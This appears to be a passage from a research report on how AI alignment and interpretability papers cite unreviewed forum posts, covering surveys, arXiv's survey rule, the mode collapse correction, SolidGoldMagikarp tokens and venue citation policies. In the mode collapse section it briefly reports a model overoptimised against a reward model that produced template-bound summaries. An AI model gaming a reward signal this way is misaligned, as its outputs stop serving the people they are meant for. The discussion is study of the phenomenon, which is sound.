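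The Nardo citation comes immediately after the list of novels and screenplays, so a third reader might think it covers only what the training text contains. In that case, it would support a fact that few people would dispute.

The second reading is best because the test concerns what kind of support the post provides. But annotators have to open the post to apply this reading properly, and those who see only the citing passage will often disagree. Counting the citation as evidence would raise the number of evidential passages in the table from two of seven (29%) to three (43%).

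Disagreements of this kind are common. *Reading Between the Citations* (2026) notes that citations in both older datasets are ambiguous at the boundaries between classes, such as whether a comparison is also a criticism. *Classification of Research Citations (CRC)* merges overlapping categories. Merging would raise agreement here too, since all three readers could label the Nardo citation as background, but it would hide whether the post has to contain sound evidence. Recording a first and a second choice for each passage would be better.

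### When the post has to be right

How much a citation matters to a paper is separate from whether the source has to be right. *Citation Classification for Behavioral Analysis of a Scientific Field* (2016), an earlier version of the study by Jurgens and colleagues, also had annotators judge whether each citation was essential to the paper or only helped to position it among other work. They judged 98% of "uses" citations essential, but only 7% of motivation citations and none of the background ones. A background citation can still support a false statement, and a paper can depend heavily on a post that is wrong about almost everything except the procedure the paper uses.

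A post cited for a definition or as a pointer mainly has to exist and remain available. A definition also has to stay the same, which isn't guaranteed when the writer can edit the post. "Simulators" would be the right source for how janus uses "simulacra" even if janus were wrong about how language models work.

To credit a post with an idea, good or bad, a paper needs a date on which the post contained that idea. Papers sometimes get the date wrong. Cunningham and colleagues date the interim report to 2023, but it appeared in December 2022, the year given in the masked regularization paper. Shanahan and colleagues cite janus's 2022 post for a view that includes a "multiverse" of characters, but later in the paper they cite a 2021 preprint by two of them for the idea that a model's possible continuations form a multiverse. The post may deserve credit for the idea of simulacra, but the multiverse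 idea appeared earlier.

Dates matter even more when authors compare their work with similar work by others. Turner and colleagues describe one similar method as independent of theirs and two others as later. They posted their work on the forum in May 2023 and released the preprint in August. A reader who knows only the preprint would think that any method published between those dates came before theirs. Citing the May post would prevent this mistake, whether or not its results have replicated.

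A post cited for a method has to describe the method well enough for other people to use, but the post's own results may not matter. Cunningham and colleagues ran their own tests of sparse autoencoders on language models, so their results don't depend on the interim report's tentative ones. But a paper that uses a method to measure something, and doesn't check the measurements, depends on the method being accurate. The logit lens gives biased readings on some models, and researchers who take those readings at face value carry the bias into their own results even if they follow the post exactly.

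The wording of a sentence that cites an argument determines whether the argument itself has to be sound. If authors write that Cotra argues that a certain danger exists, they need only report her argument accurately, including its assumption that companies take no more than the obvious precautions. The argument has to be sound and its assumptions have to hold if they assert the danger themselves and cite her for it.

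A post cited as evidence has to meet the highest standard, because its observations must be sound and must match the claim. The evidence that Cunningham and colleagues cite from the interim report comes largely from artificial data. It supports the claim that an autoencoder can recover features chosen in advance, for which the paper also cites a theoretical source. Results on artificial data would be much weaker evidence that autoencoders recover the true features of a real language model, because nobody knows what those features are.

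The damage a wrong post would do also depends on what else supports the claim. A 1975 citation scheme by Chubin and Moitra, quoted in *Scaling In, Not Up?* (2026), separates sources that a paper's findings depend on from those that add an independent supporting observation. The Kissane citation is of the second kind. Yu and colleagues ran their own test, in which three models without safety training refused 48%, 35% and 16% of a set of harmful requests, so their starting point would hold even if the post were wrong. The figures fit the claim that such models refuse some requests, although the paper's phrase "small fraction" doesn't describe 48% well.

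## How survey and position papers pass on forum ideas

An author who wants to use an idea from a forum post can often cite a survey that describes the idea instead of citing the post. The survey is easier to defend to a reader who distrusts forums, and one citation can cover several ideas. If a survey cites the post and later papers cite only the survey, those papers spread the idea without listing the post in their references. A position paper, which argues for a view instead of summarising a field, can have the same effect.

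Counts of forum citations miss this kind of influence, because a later paper that cites the survey instead of five posts adds nothing to the count.

### Forty-one posts in one reference list

Bereska and Gavves (2024) wrote *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* to bring together a field whose most accessible introductions were scattered across blogs and lists. In a hand count for this report in late 2026, 41 of the paper's 375 references (10.9%) were to forum posts, with the venue listed as the Alignment Forum for 31 and LessWrong for 10. The count excludes nine references to Neel Nanda's blog and a few with no venue, so it would rise if any of those also appeared on a forum. Neither Bereska nor Gavves wrote any of the 41 posts.

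The share is almost three times the 3.9% in Arora and colleagues' paper on neurons and circuits, but one survey isn't enough to establish what is usual for surveys. Adding this one survey to the two research papers in the earlier hand count raises density from 2.3% to 8.7%, while prevalence rises only from one paper in two to two in three.

In the survey's chapter on why interpretability matters for AI safety, 19 of the 57 works cited (33%) are forum posts, compared with 7 of about 90 (8%) in the chapter on methods. Bereska and Gavves mostly cite papers for how to look inside a network, but rely heavily on posts for arguments about whether doing so will help. They cite John Wentworth's post for the proposal to find a model's internal search process and point it at human values, and posts by Nate Soares and Nicholas Kross for the worry that interpretability research could speed up dangerous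 AI. Later authors who cite the survey for its safety case therefore rely on forum arguments more than the overall share of posts among its citations suggests.

An automatic count would have missed nearly all of the 41 entries. Only one includes a web address, and the ten LessWrong entries give the name as "Less Wrong", so a search for "LessWrong" finds none of them.

### What the survey does with "Simulators"

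Bereska and Gavves cite janus's post "Simulators" several times in their survey. Shanahan and colleagues had already borrowed some of the post's vocabulary for their position paper on role-play, which *Nature* published in November 2023, and the survey cites that paper too.

It presents the post's central idea as a "simulation hypothesis", which appears in four forms:

| Place in the survey | Claim | Source cited there |
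|---|---|---|
| Numbered hypothesis | A model trained to predict text will simulate the causal processes behind the text, if training optimises it strongly enough | janus |
| Main text | Such models could develop internal models of the world | janus; Shanahan and colleagues |
| End of the chapter | Language models may have complex world models, as the hypothesis suggests and interpretability studies support | None |
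| Glossary | Predictive models will learn to simulate the real processes behind their training data once they are large enough, and can then behave in ways characteristic of general intelligence | janus |

The claim is more cautious in the main text than in the numbered hypothesis. The glossary also changes the condition from strong optimisation to large scale. These differ because a model can be large and still badly trained.

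The survey also cites interpretability studies in which models trained on chess or Othello games represented the state of the board. These studies support the milder claim about world models but are only weak evidence for the numbered hypothesis. A model that tracks the board has learned part of what produced the moves, but it need not simulate how the players choose them.

A second numbered hypothesis concerns what a predictive model can simulate. janus wrote that such a model can simulate agents with any objectives and any degree of optimality, and added in brackets that the model's power sets an upper limit. Bereska and Gavves keep the sentence almost word for word but omit the bracketed limit. Without it, the hypothesis seems to allow a small, weak model to simulate an agent far more capable than any it could predict.

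The meaning of "simulacra" shifts too. The survey's main text follows janus in using the word for the characters or other things that a model simulates, but its glossary defines simulacra as the model's text outputs. This blurs the difference between a character and the character's words. An author who takes the glossary's definition and credits it to janus would slightly misstate what the post says.

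Citing the post and the *Nature* paper side by side in the main text may also lead readers to assume that the journal's reviewers examined the simulation hypothesis. The *Nature* paper is mainly about how to describe chatbots, so it is a better source for the vocabulary than for a prediction about what models will learn.

Searches for this report found no later paper that cites the survey instead of the post for either hypothesis. Such a paper might contain the sentence "Language models simulate the processes that produced their training data (Bereska and Gavves, 2024)". This invented sentence leaves out janus, the condition about optimisation and the fact that the claim is a hypothesis. A reader could still recover all three from the survey, which names janus in the numbered hypothesis.

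### Losing the hedges

The survey's account of sparse autoencoders shows how citing several sources together can make a tentative result look firmer. Bereska and Gavves write that the features autoencoders find score higher on automated tests of interpretability and are more likely to represent a single concept. They cite three sources for this claim, including Sharkey's interim report of December 2022.

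In those automated tests, a language model describes what a feature responds to, and a score measures how well the description fits. The report can hardly support the claim about scores, because OpenAI researchers introduced the method only in 2023. The report is relevant to the second claim, but its results on a real language model were tentative. The other two sources may well support the whole sentence, but because all three are cited together at the end, a reader can't tell which source supports which half.

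Elsewhere the survey describes the same report more precisely, stating that it used a toy model in which researchers could trace the features. So a later author's understanding of the evidence may depend on which page of the survey they read.

The survey also omits the logit lens's main practical weakness, its biased readings. It credits nostalgebraist and lists the tuned lens as an extension, but doesn't mention that the tuned lens reduces this bias. Researchers who learned the method only from the survey wouldn't know to check for it. However, Bereska and Gavves class the lens as purely observational and recommend following it with experiments that change the network, so they do keep the most important caution, that the lens alone can't establish causes.

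A review can also cite research papers in place of a forum post. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a later review, cites Bereska and Gavves twice in its introduction, first in a list of nine recent reviews and then for ways of classifying interpretability research. Neither citation is for a forum idea. When the review introduces sparse dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, it cites "Huben et al., 2024" and an Anthropic paper, but not the interim report.

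The first of those is apparently the conference version of the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, with a different first author. Sharkey co-wrote the post, so he knew about it. This passage cites the paper version instead of the post, and the survey played no part in that change.

### What a good survey adds

Bereska and Gavves chose 41 LessWrong posts for their review and put them in context. Newcomers otherwise have no quick way to tell which of the site's thousands of posts interpretability researchers take seriously. The two explain, for example, that causal scrubbing is the most permissive of three related ways to test a hypothesis about a network, which readers might not learn from the original post alone. They also cite critics, including Charbel-Raphaël, who argues in a post against almost every theory of how interpretability will make AI safer.

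Selection by experts isn't the same as refereeing, though. At ten minutes per reference, a reviewer would need more than 62 hours to check all 375 references, so a peer-reviewed survey probably contains some claims that no reviewer has checked. The experts may also have a stake in which posts are cited. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* has nearly 30 authors, and at least ten of them wrote or co-wrote forum posts that Bereska and Gavves cite. These authors are well placed to judge which posts matter, but they would also benefit from citations to their own posts.

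Long author lists can suggest more agreement than there is. Sharkey and colleagues warn that their review is a synthesis by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and doesn't necessarily represent the views of any individual author or their employer. Citing it as the consensus of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities would ignore that warning.

Surveys on arXiv are more stable than posts, but they can still change. Jiaming Ji and colleagues, for example, note that they will keep updating *AI Alignment* (2023), their broad survey. Unless a citation gives the version number, a reader may open a later version in which the relevant passage has changed or been removed.

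Authors can keep most of these advantages and still credit the source by citing the post for the idea and the survey for its context. This adds one line to the reference list.

### arXiv's rule on surveys and position papers

On 31 October 2025, arXiv made this route harder for computer scientists. In *Attention Authors* (2025), it announced that authors can submit a survey or position paper to the computer science category only after a journal or conference has peer reviewed and accepted it. They have to send proof of acceptance, according to The Decoder, and arXiv will probably reject the paper without it.

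404 Media overstated arXiv's rule when it opened its report by saying that arXiv would no longer accept survey and position papers. arXiv still accepts those that have been peer reviewed. The report also quotes arXiv's complaint that many of the surveys it receives are "little more than annotated bibliographies", which arXiv blames on a flood of AI-generated submissions.

arXiv gave no figures for that flood, and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, went looking for some. Using two methods for detecting AI-generated text, the study found that it was more common in review papers than in other research papers. But the number of AI-generated papers was almost six times higher among the other papers. Both can be true because reviews are a small part of the total. If 20% of 1,000 reviews and 10% of 12,000 other papers were AI-generated, there would be 200 in the first group and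 1,200 in the second. The rule therefore targets the group with the higher rate but leaves most AI-generated papers alone.

The effects will also vary by subject. Antoniak estimates that Computers and Society, an arXiv computer science subcategory, could lose half its papers. If surveys and position papers on AI policy are filed there more often than surveys of interpretability methods, they would probably be affected more.

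arXiv has added other restrictions since, without lifting this one:

- In May 2026 it announced one-year bans for authors who submit AI-generated text without checking it. ETV Bharat (2026) reports that a journal or conference must then accept anything those authors write before they can post it, so they face the survey rule for all their papers.
- On 1 October 2026 it limited how much anyone can submit, in every category. The Insider (2026) gives the limit as two papers per calendar month. A paper with several authors counts only against the person who uploads it, so the limit should rarely stop a survey team.

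*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) calls the October limit a stopgap. Submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. That growth makes an early return to looser rules for surveys unlikely. The Decoder reports that arXiv may extend the survey rule to other fields if they have the same problem.

Surveys and position papers about alignment still appear on arXiv. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a large survey of interpretability, was posted there about a year after the announcement. The reference list of *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) includes two arXiv preprints from May and August 2026 whose titles begin with "Position:", one of them about the alignment community. These papers may all have been accepted elsewhere first, so they don't show that arXiv is failing to enforce the rule.

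The more likely effect is delay, since a survey of a fast-moving topic may now wait months for a decision. Until it appears, authors who want to credit a forum idea have to cite the post or its paper version, so direct forum citations could rise for the newest ideas. Once the survey comes out, a conference or journal will already have approved it, which could make later authors more willing to cite it instead of the posts.

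Some surveys will probably appear elsewhere. The Stanford Digital Repository has invited the university's authors to post their surveys and position papers there, with a permanent identifier and no wait for peer review. Others may go on the forums themselves, as a survey of alignment research agendas did on LessWrong in 2023. That survey is one of the 41 posts that Bereska and Gavves cite. A paper that cites a survey like that is still citing a forum post, but the writers of the posts the survey summarises can lose credit in the same way.

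## Unreviewed forum results cited as established findings

Researchers have tested the results reported in three well-known forum posts from 2022 and 2023. All three posts describe real behaviour, but one attributed it to the wrong training method. Later experiments by other people gave some support to that post's original claim about the method.

### The mode collapse post

In *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), janus, who worked at the AI safety company Conjecture, published a long set of observations about text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model further trained to follow instructions. The post, dated 8 November on Conjecture's copy, compared the model with davinci, an earlier one trained only to predict text. janus used "mode collapse", already the name of a problem in another kind of generative network, to mean a language model's drastic bias towards particular answers.

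When janus asked text-davinci-002 "are bugs real?", it replied almost identically every time that there is no one answer to the question, often giving the next token a probability above 99%. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its choices fairly evenly, with 42 slightly more likely, while text-davinci-002 was much more likely to choose 97. Other prompts changed the most likely number, but text-davinci-002 usually still gave it a probability of between 10% and 70%. An exception was a prompt that imitated a Python interpreter, for which text-davinci-002 chose more evenly than davinci did.

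Some people suggested to janus that the model merely behaved as if its temperature were too low. Temperature (T) is a setting that sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities:

p′ᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

That doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because raising the temperature did not restore variety in *Mysteries of mode collapse*. A temperature of 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text soon turned into nonsense. An invented example shows why. Suppose a model gives one stock token a probability of 99%, ten sensible alternatives 0.05% each and 50,000 nonsensical tokens 0.00001% each. At a temperature of 2, the stock token falls to about 6%, but the sensible alternatives together get only about 1%, and the nonsensical tokens get 93%.

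janus also edited the model's replies partway through and let it continue. It often returned to the same ending, once word for word.

janus called the post an "infodump" and moved the hypotheses to a separate draft, leaving only observations. But the original title was "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF", and the text treated RLHF as the model's training method throughout.

### A correction after eleven days

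In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* (19 November 2022), janus reported that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. janus shortened the original post's title and put a correction at the top, but left the body unchanged and asked readers to substitute "mystery method" for RLHF in its explanations of this model's behaviour.

A commenter soon linked to OpenAI's description of its models. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with FeedME, a form of supervised fine-tuning in which the model learns to imitate answers written by people and model outputs that human raters had scored 7 out of 7. OpenAI had used RLHF for the next model, text-davinci-003.

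The correction is therefore well supported, but it doesn't entirely rule out RLHF as a cause. Another commenter had asked Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, which models produced the highly rated outputs, and he said a mix of previously trained models had. If some of those models had been trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 may have picked up their behavior from those outputs. Outsiders couldn't check this because they didn't have the training data.

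Informal review had not caught the error before the post came out. janus had discussed the model's odd behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people over several months, and nobody had objected. The post's acknowledgments thank people at OpenAI and Anthropic for discussions.

Anyone who follows a link to the post now sees the correction first. But papers that already cite the post don't change, and readers who see its old title in a reference list without opening the link still get the mistaken claim. An author who cites a corrected post should give its current title and the date of the version used.

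janus still thought that RLHF could cause mode collapse, and pointed to two other examples in the post. OpenAI had published summaries from a model that it had trained too hard against a reward model, and they all followed one template, down to the misspellings. Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, had also described a model that learned to produce positive text and steered every story towards a wedding party. Both are extreme cases, and the wedding story is an anecdote.

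### How papers cited it

The uncorrected version was online for only 11 days, and a brief search for this report found no paper that cited it in that time. At least one paper made a strong claim two months after the correction. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 19 January 2023) says that models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning often show mode collapse, and calls this difference from pre-trained models "pretty well-understood". Its citation, labelled "Jan22a", is almost certainly to janus's post.

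Hubinger and colleagues probably knew about the correction. janus's post thanks Hubinger for discussions, and the paper names FeedME about three pages earlier, where it treats the method as essentially the same as reinforcement learning. If the two methods are essentially the same, the correction hardly matters to their claim. But someone who reads only the citing sentence won't learn that the claim depends on this assumption.

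They also offer a theoretical reason to expect mode collapse that doesn't depend on the post. It uses KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, whose value depends on the order of the two. If H is the distribution of human text and M is the model's, pre-training penalises D(H‖M) and RLHF is closer to penalising D(M‖H). Suppose people give answers A and B equally often and a model always gives A. Then D(M‖H) is log 2, or about 0.69, while D(H‖M) is infinite because the model never gives B. RLHF would therefore penalise this model far less than pre-training would. This is a good reason to look for mode collapse, but it doesn't show how large the effect is in practice.

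*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta et al., 2023) cites the post more cautiously, first as an example of "speculation" about how RLHF affects the variety of a model's outputs and later for an effect that people had "hypothesised". The paper then tests this effect, and it went through peer review at ICLR.

### What controlled tests found

Kirk and colleagues trained Meta's LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts by imitating examples, then trained a copy of the resulting model further with RLHF. For each of 500 posts, they drew 16 summaries from each model and measured variety by wording, by meaning, and by how often the summaries contradicted or implied one another. The RLHF model's summaries varied much less in wording and meaning, but there was no meaningful difference on the contradiction and implication measure.

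Kirk and colleagues also compared summaries of different posts. The RLHF model's summaries were again less varied in wording and meaning, but only slightly. They believe this is the first rigorous demonstration that RLHF makes a model's answers to different prompts more alike, and cite janus for the hypothesis. But most of janus's post is about a different pattern, in which text-davinci-002 usually gave different stock answers to different prompts. Only the wedding anecdote describes a model that converged on the same subject whatever the prompt.

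Initial tests on following instructions showed no meaningful difference between the models. Kirk and colleagues suspect that their measures don't suit long answers. Another possible reason is that the comparison model was trained on outputs from text-davinci-003, an RLHF model, and may have copied its lack of variety. Leike raised the same problem about text-davinci-002 in his answer.

Their experiments compare RLHF with supervised fine-tuning, so they don't test what janus observed, which was a difference between a fine-tuned model and one that had only learned to predict text. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a forum post from March 2023, comes closer to testing it. It reports more collapse in text-davinci-002 than in RLHF models, and some cases where RLHF models gave more varied outputs than base models. After working with samples, a commenter in the LessWrong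 thread had the opposite impression, and ranked davinci as the most varied and text-davinci-003 as the least.

Part of the disagreement may be about what to measure. The controlled study *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes variety in a model's next-token predictions from variety in its complete outputs, and finds that supervised and reward-based training affect them differently. A model could be very sure of nearly every token and still produce different answers if the few uncertain tokens come early.

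*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives another theoretical reason to expect RLHF to narrow a model's answers, which is that it greatly overrepresents majority preferences. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the model starts out giving both equally often. On the standard assumptions, after ideal training the odds of A are

P(A)/P(B) = (0.6/0.4)^(1/β),

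where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. With β = 1, the model gives A 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, the odds are about 58 to 1, so it gives A 98% of the time. A stronger penalty should therefore preserve variety, but when Kirk and colleagues strengthened it, the variety of summaries for each post fell further. The formula describes perfectly completed training, and real training evidently departs from it.

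Authors no longer need janus's post to support the claim about RLHF. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) supports it with four papers instead. Reviewed results can also lose their qualifications when cited. For example, *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites Kirk and colleagues, among others, for reduced variety, but doesn't mention the measure that showed no difference or the null result on instructions. Janus's post is still the right source for janus's observations of text-davinci-002 and for bringing the term "mode collapse" into discussions of language models.

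### Tokens that models could not repeat

In February 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins published "SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)" on LessWrong. While studying how GPT models represent tokens, they noticed a group of strange tokens, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", which was apparently a Reddit username. GPT-3 models often couldn't repeat these tokens when asked. Some replies were evasive or insulting, and a model asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp" could answer "distribute".

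Rumbelow and Watkins suggested a partial explanation. Developers fix a model's vocabulary before training, often using text other than the training data. A username that appears thousands of times in that text can get its own token but hardly appear in the training data, so the model would learn almost nothing about the token. Rumbelow and Watkins couldn't confirm this for GPT-3 because OpenAI had released neither the model nor its training data.

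"Fishing for Magikarp" (Land and Bartolo, 2024) cites the post for the phenomenon and tests the idea across many open models. Land and Bartolo first looked for signs of poor training in each model's weights. In many models, for example, the numbers that represent a token stay unusually small if the token rarely appears in training. They then prompted each model to repeat the most suspicious tokens, about 2% of its vocabulary, and counted a token as under-trained if the model never gave it a probability of at least 1%.

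Typically 5–50% of the candidates failed, or 0.1–1% of the whole vocabulary. In a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's, that would be about 50 to 500 tokens. Because OLMo's training data is public, Land and Bartolo could also compare the warning signs with how often each token had appeared in that data, and the two matched well.

This strongly supports the forum post's explanation and shows that the problem wasn't limited to OpenAI's models. It isn't evidence about the insults and evasions, because the test only recorded whether a model could repeat the token. Authors can reasonably cite the post for discovering the behaviour in GPT-3, but a claim about how common such tokens are needs Land and Bartolo's figures.

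### From a grokking post to a reviewed paper

Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum's August 2022 post on grokking, which arXiv refused, had the most thorough analysis of the three. They trained a very small transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, meaning that it starts again from 0 after 112, as a clock starts again after 12. The network first memorised its training examples, then much later began to get new ones right. By examining its weights and activity, Nanda and Lieberum worked out that it treats addition as rotation around a circle. Put simply, it scores each possible answer c to a + b by

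score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

using only a few values of k, and picks the answer with the highest score.

The same method works on an ordinary clock, with 12 in place of 113. For 9 + 5, the right answer is 2. With k = 1, the answer 2 scores 1 and the answer 3 scores 0.87, which is nearly as high. With k = 5, the answer 2 scores 1 again, but 3 scores −0.87. Adding the two scores for each answer gives 2 for the right answer and 0 for 3.

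The paper version, "Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability", came out as a preprint in January 2023 and appeared at ICLR that year, with Lawrence Chan, Jess Smith and Jacob Steinhardt as additional authors. Both versions describe the same algorithm. The post discusses at length the idea that grokking is one example of sudden "phase changes" in training, and speculates about what this might mean for alignment. The paper concentrates on quantities that change gradually while the network's performance on new examples still looks flat. It divides training into memorisation, formation of the general method, and a clean-up stage in which the network discards what it memorised. It also tests the algorithm by removing the relevant frequencies from the network and measuring how much worse it performs.

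Peer review didn't settle how general Nanda and Lieberum's result was. In "The Clock and the Pizza" (2023), Ziqian Zhong, Ziming Liu, Max Tegmark and Jacob Andreas found that networks with a somewhat different design can learn another algorithm for modular addition. Nanda and Lieberum's account of their own network still holds, but a paper that cited either the forum post or the peer-reviewed version as showing how neural networks in general do the task would be claiming too much.

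### Comparing forum posts with the rest of the literature

These cases can't show how often forum results fail, because the posts were chosen for their interest. Even if they were a random sample, one mistaken cause in three posts would give a 95% interval of about 6% to 79% for the rate of such mistakes.

Researchers also tend to check results that attract attention. Suppose that 20% of results are wrong in both forum posts and reviewed papers. If researchers retest 50 papers and 10 posts, they should expect to find 10 mistaken papers and only 2 mistaken posts. A fair comparison would draw posts, preprints and reviewed papers at random from the same years and retest them in the same way.

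*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* has early data on how alignment papers support their claims, but not on how often those claims are wrong. Its author, Keivan Navaie, coded ten papers alone as a pilot for the larger study the paper proposes.

| Practice | Papers out of 10 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reports worst-case or adversarial results | 4 | 17–69% |
| Meets the standard for transparency | 1 | 2–40% |
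| Cites independent verification of its central claim | 0 | 0–28% |
| Discusses remaining risk or uncertainty | 9 | 60–98% |
| Meets the standard for complete reporting | 1 | 2–40% |

Navaie concludes that independent verification cannot be common in the field. Ten papers are too few to support that conclusion, since the interval includes rates above one in four. The measure is also hard for a new paper to meet, because other teams usually replicate a result after it comes out. Land and Bartolo's tests, for example, wouldn't have counted in favour of the original SolidGoldMagikarp post.

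The paper also includes an audit of eight influential alignment papers, not randomly chosen, each scored from 0 to 2 on eight principles. The text describes scores for independent verification as near zero in every group of papers, but the table gives averages of 0.75 to 1.00 in three of the four groups. The average across all eight papers is about 0.63, so many had partial evidence of independent verification. Uncertainty accounting, which requires a structured list of what could be wrong, does score zero in all eight papers.

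Neither sample includes forum posts, so the figures don't show how posts compare with papers. They suggest that a lack of independent verification is fairly typical of alignment research, and critics shouldn't treat it as a fault peculiar to forums. The paper cites forum writing by Alex Flint and Nora Ammann for arguments and concepts.

Navaie proposes standards that become stricter as more depends on a claim. Researchers doing exploratory work must label their conjectures clearly, list their main uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. For empirical claims that researchers use to decide what to work on, they must also provide an analysis plan or advance registration, report negative results in full and share the materials for a replication. By these standards, janus's post was exploratory work whose original title presented a conjecture as a fact. Hubinger and colleagues called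 mode collapse well understood on the strength of that post, which has none of the extra evidence the stricter standard requires.

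## What venue rules say about citing unreviewed work

No major machine learning venue appears to forbid citing forum posts. The rules mostly concern how much authors have to do about earlier unreviewed work. A venue can require them to cite it, discuss how their own work differs from it, or compare the two experimentally. Venues excuse authors from comparisons more readily than from citations because an experiment can take weeks.

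### Citing, discussing and comparing

The table covers earlier work that has not been peer reviewed. ACL is the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the main conferences on language processing, and TMLR is the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

| Venue | Cite | Discuss | Compare by experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL | Yes, but authors may be excused for missing obscure work | Yes, as far as feasible | In principle, unless the work is less than three months old at the deadline |
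| NeurIPS 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, but only as far as feasible for work posted after 1 March 2026 |
| ICLR 2026 | Strongly encouraged if the authors know the work | No separate rule | Not required |
| ICML 2026 | Depends on the subfield | Depends on the subfield; optional for work less than two months old at the deadline | No separate rule |
| TMLR reviewer guide | No rule | No rule | No rule |

ACL has the most detailed rules. Since 2018 it has asked authors to cite relevant work regardless of how it reached the community, and required them to credit anything that influenced them. Refereed publications take priority, so if one has replaced a preprint, authors should cite the refereed version, with or without the preprint. By analogy, someone who uses the grokking algorithm could cite the ICLR paper alone, but would still need to cite Nanda and Lieberum's post for its speculation about alignment,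 which the paper leaves out.

ACL adds in its advice to authors that unreviewed research should "appear sound" before they have to cite it. That seems sensible for forum posts, which vary widely in quality. But an author who took an idea from a flawed post should still cite it.

NeurIPS (2026) is stricter, because it treats arXiv papers and published papers alike. Any paper that influenced a submission counts as prior work, however recent it is, and authors must cite and discuss it. ICLR's 2026 reviewer guide, by contrast, notes that arXiv is not peer-reviewed and excuses authors from comparing their work with papers found only there, even old ones. Reviewers may tell authors about such a paper but can't reject a submission for lacking the comparison.

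ICLR has let authors leave out related preprints, but they must still credit any source they used, such as the source of a method. In its 2026 policy on language models, ICLR quotes its Code of Ethics, under which "all contributions to the research must be acknowledged". For the 2027 conference, however, ICLR tells authors to cite all related work, including their own arXiv papers. A search in October 2026 found no reviewer guide for that conference, so it is unclear whether the exemption from comparisons continues.

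ICML leaves the most to judgement. Reviewers follow the subfield's best practice when deciding whether authors should have discussed an unreviewed paper, and can ask the area chair, the senior researcher who oversees the reviews. This probably favors citing forum posts in interpretability, where Arora and colleagues' ICML paper cites three of them. The rule is also somewhat circular, because if authors in a subfield rarely cite posts, later authors are excused from citing them too.

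TMLR asks its reviewers whether the evidence supports a paper's claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested. The reviewer guide has no rule on unreviewed sources, but TMLR's acceptance criteria and editorial policies are on separate pages. Given those two questions, failing to cite a forum post would matter mainly when a paper claims to be the first to do something.

None of these rules on citation mentions blogs or forums. NeurIPS mentions personal websites and social media, but only as places where authors may have posted their own submission. ACL defines a preprint broadly, as any "non-refereed paper posted online", but the definition comes from anonymity rules that no longer apply to new submissions, and it doesn't define "paper". A post that reports an experiment would probably qualify, but it is less clear whether an essay such as "Simulators" would.

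An author could argue that rules about papers don't cover posts. This is a weak excuse for not citing a post that shaped the work, since the author owes the same credit whether the idea came from a PDF or a web page. It is a better excuse for not having searched the forums. The planned Alignment Journal would have more reason than the general venues to state whether its rules cover posts.

### When reviewers object to a source

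A reviewer can object to how a paper uses a source even when the rules allow citing it. ICLR's 2026 reviewer guide includes, as an example of a good review, one from an earlier conference that recommends rejection. The paper proposes a fix for a supposed problem in reinforcement learning and cites several sources, including a workshop paper, to establish that the problem exists. The reviewer notes that ICLR rejected the conference version of the workshop paper in 2018, after reviewers found serious issues, and concludes that it "is not work to build upon".

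The reviewer objects to known faults in the cited work, not only to its lack of review. Forum posts rarely have a rejection on record, but a reviewer could point to critical comments under a post instead. An author who cited janus's mode collapse post for its original claim about RLHF would be especially open to this objection, because the correction is at the top of the page.

The reviewer also complains that the paper has no experiment of its own that clearly shows the problem. If it had included one, the workshop paper would have mattered much less. Authors who rely on a forum post to show that a problem exists can protect themselves by also running their own experiment, as Yu and colleagues did when they measured refusals.

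### Checks for invented references

Language models sometimes produce references to works that don't exist, and venues have begun to check for them. For its 2026 conference, which received 19,525 valid submissions, ICLR used software to extract the references and look them up in several bibliographic databases and a web search. ICLR admits that the system had a "significant false positive rate". For example, it flagged real papers whose foreign-language titles the authors had translated into English.

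Area chairs therefore checked the flagged references first, and the program chairs then checked them all again, so at least three people looked at each flagged paper. ICLR desk-rejected every paper with a confirmed invented reference, removing it without a normal decision on its merits, and let authors appeal. It desk-rejected 779 submissions in total (4%), an unstated number of them for invented references.

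ACL applied the same penalty after acceptance, removing more than 100 papers from its 2026 conference because they cited literature that didn't exist. ACL requires citations to be "verified and real artifacts", and an ordinary forum post meets that standard.

EACL, ACL's European conference, uses more worrying wording for 2027. It has partnered with GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, to find references that "do not exist in academic databases". Taken literally, that describes most forum posts. Senior committee members will check every flagged entry, but EACL may desk-reject a paper with even one unverifiable reference and bar its authors from the conference for two years.

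EMNLP, another ACL conference, adopted the same screening for 2026, according to GPTZero. EMNLP's *Call for Main Conference Papers* lists "hallucinated citations" among the grounds for desk rejection. EMNLP then rejected 258 papers because of problems with their references, according to *258篇论文因参考文献问题被拒* (2026), a blog post by Paperpal, which sells writing software.

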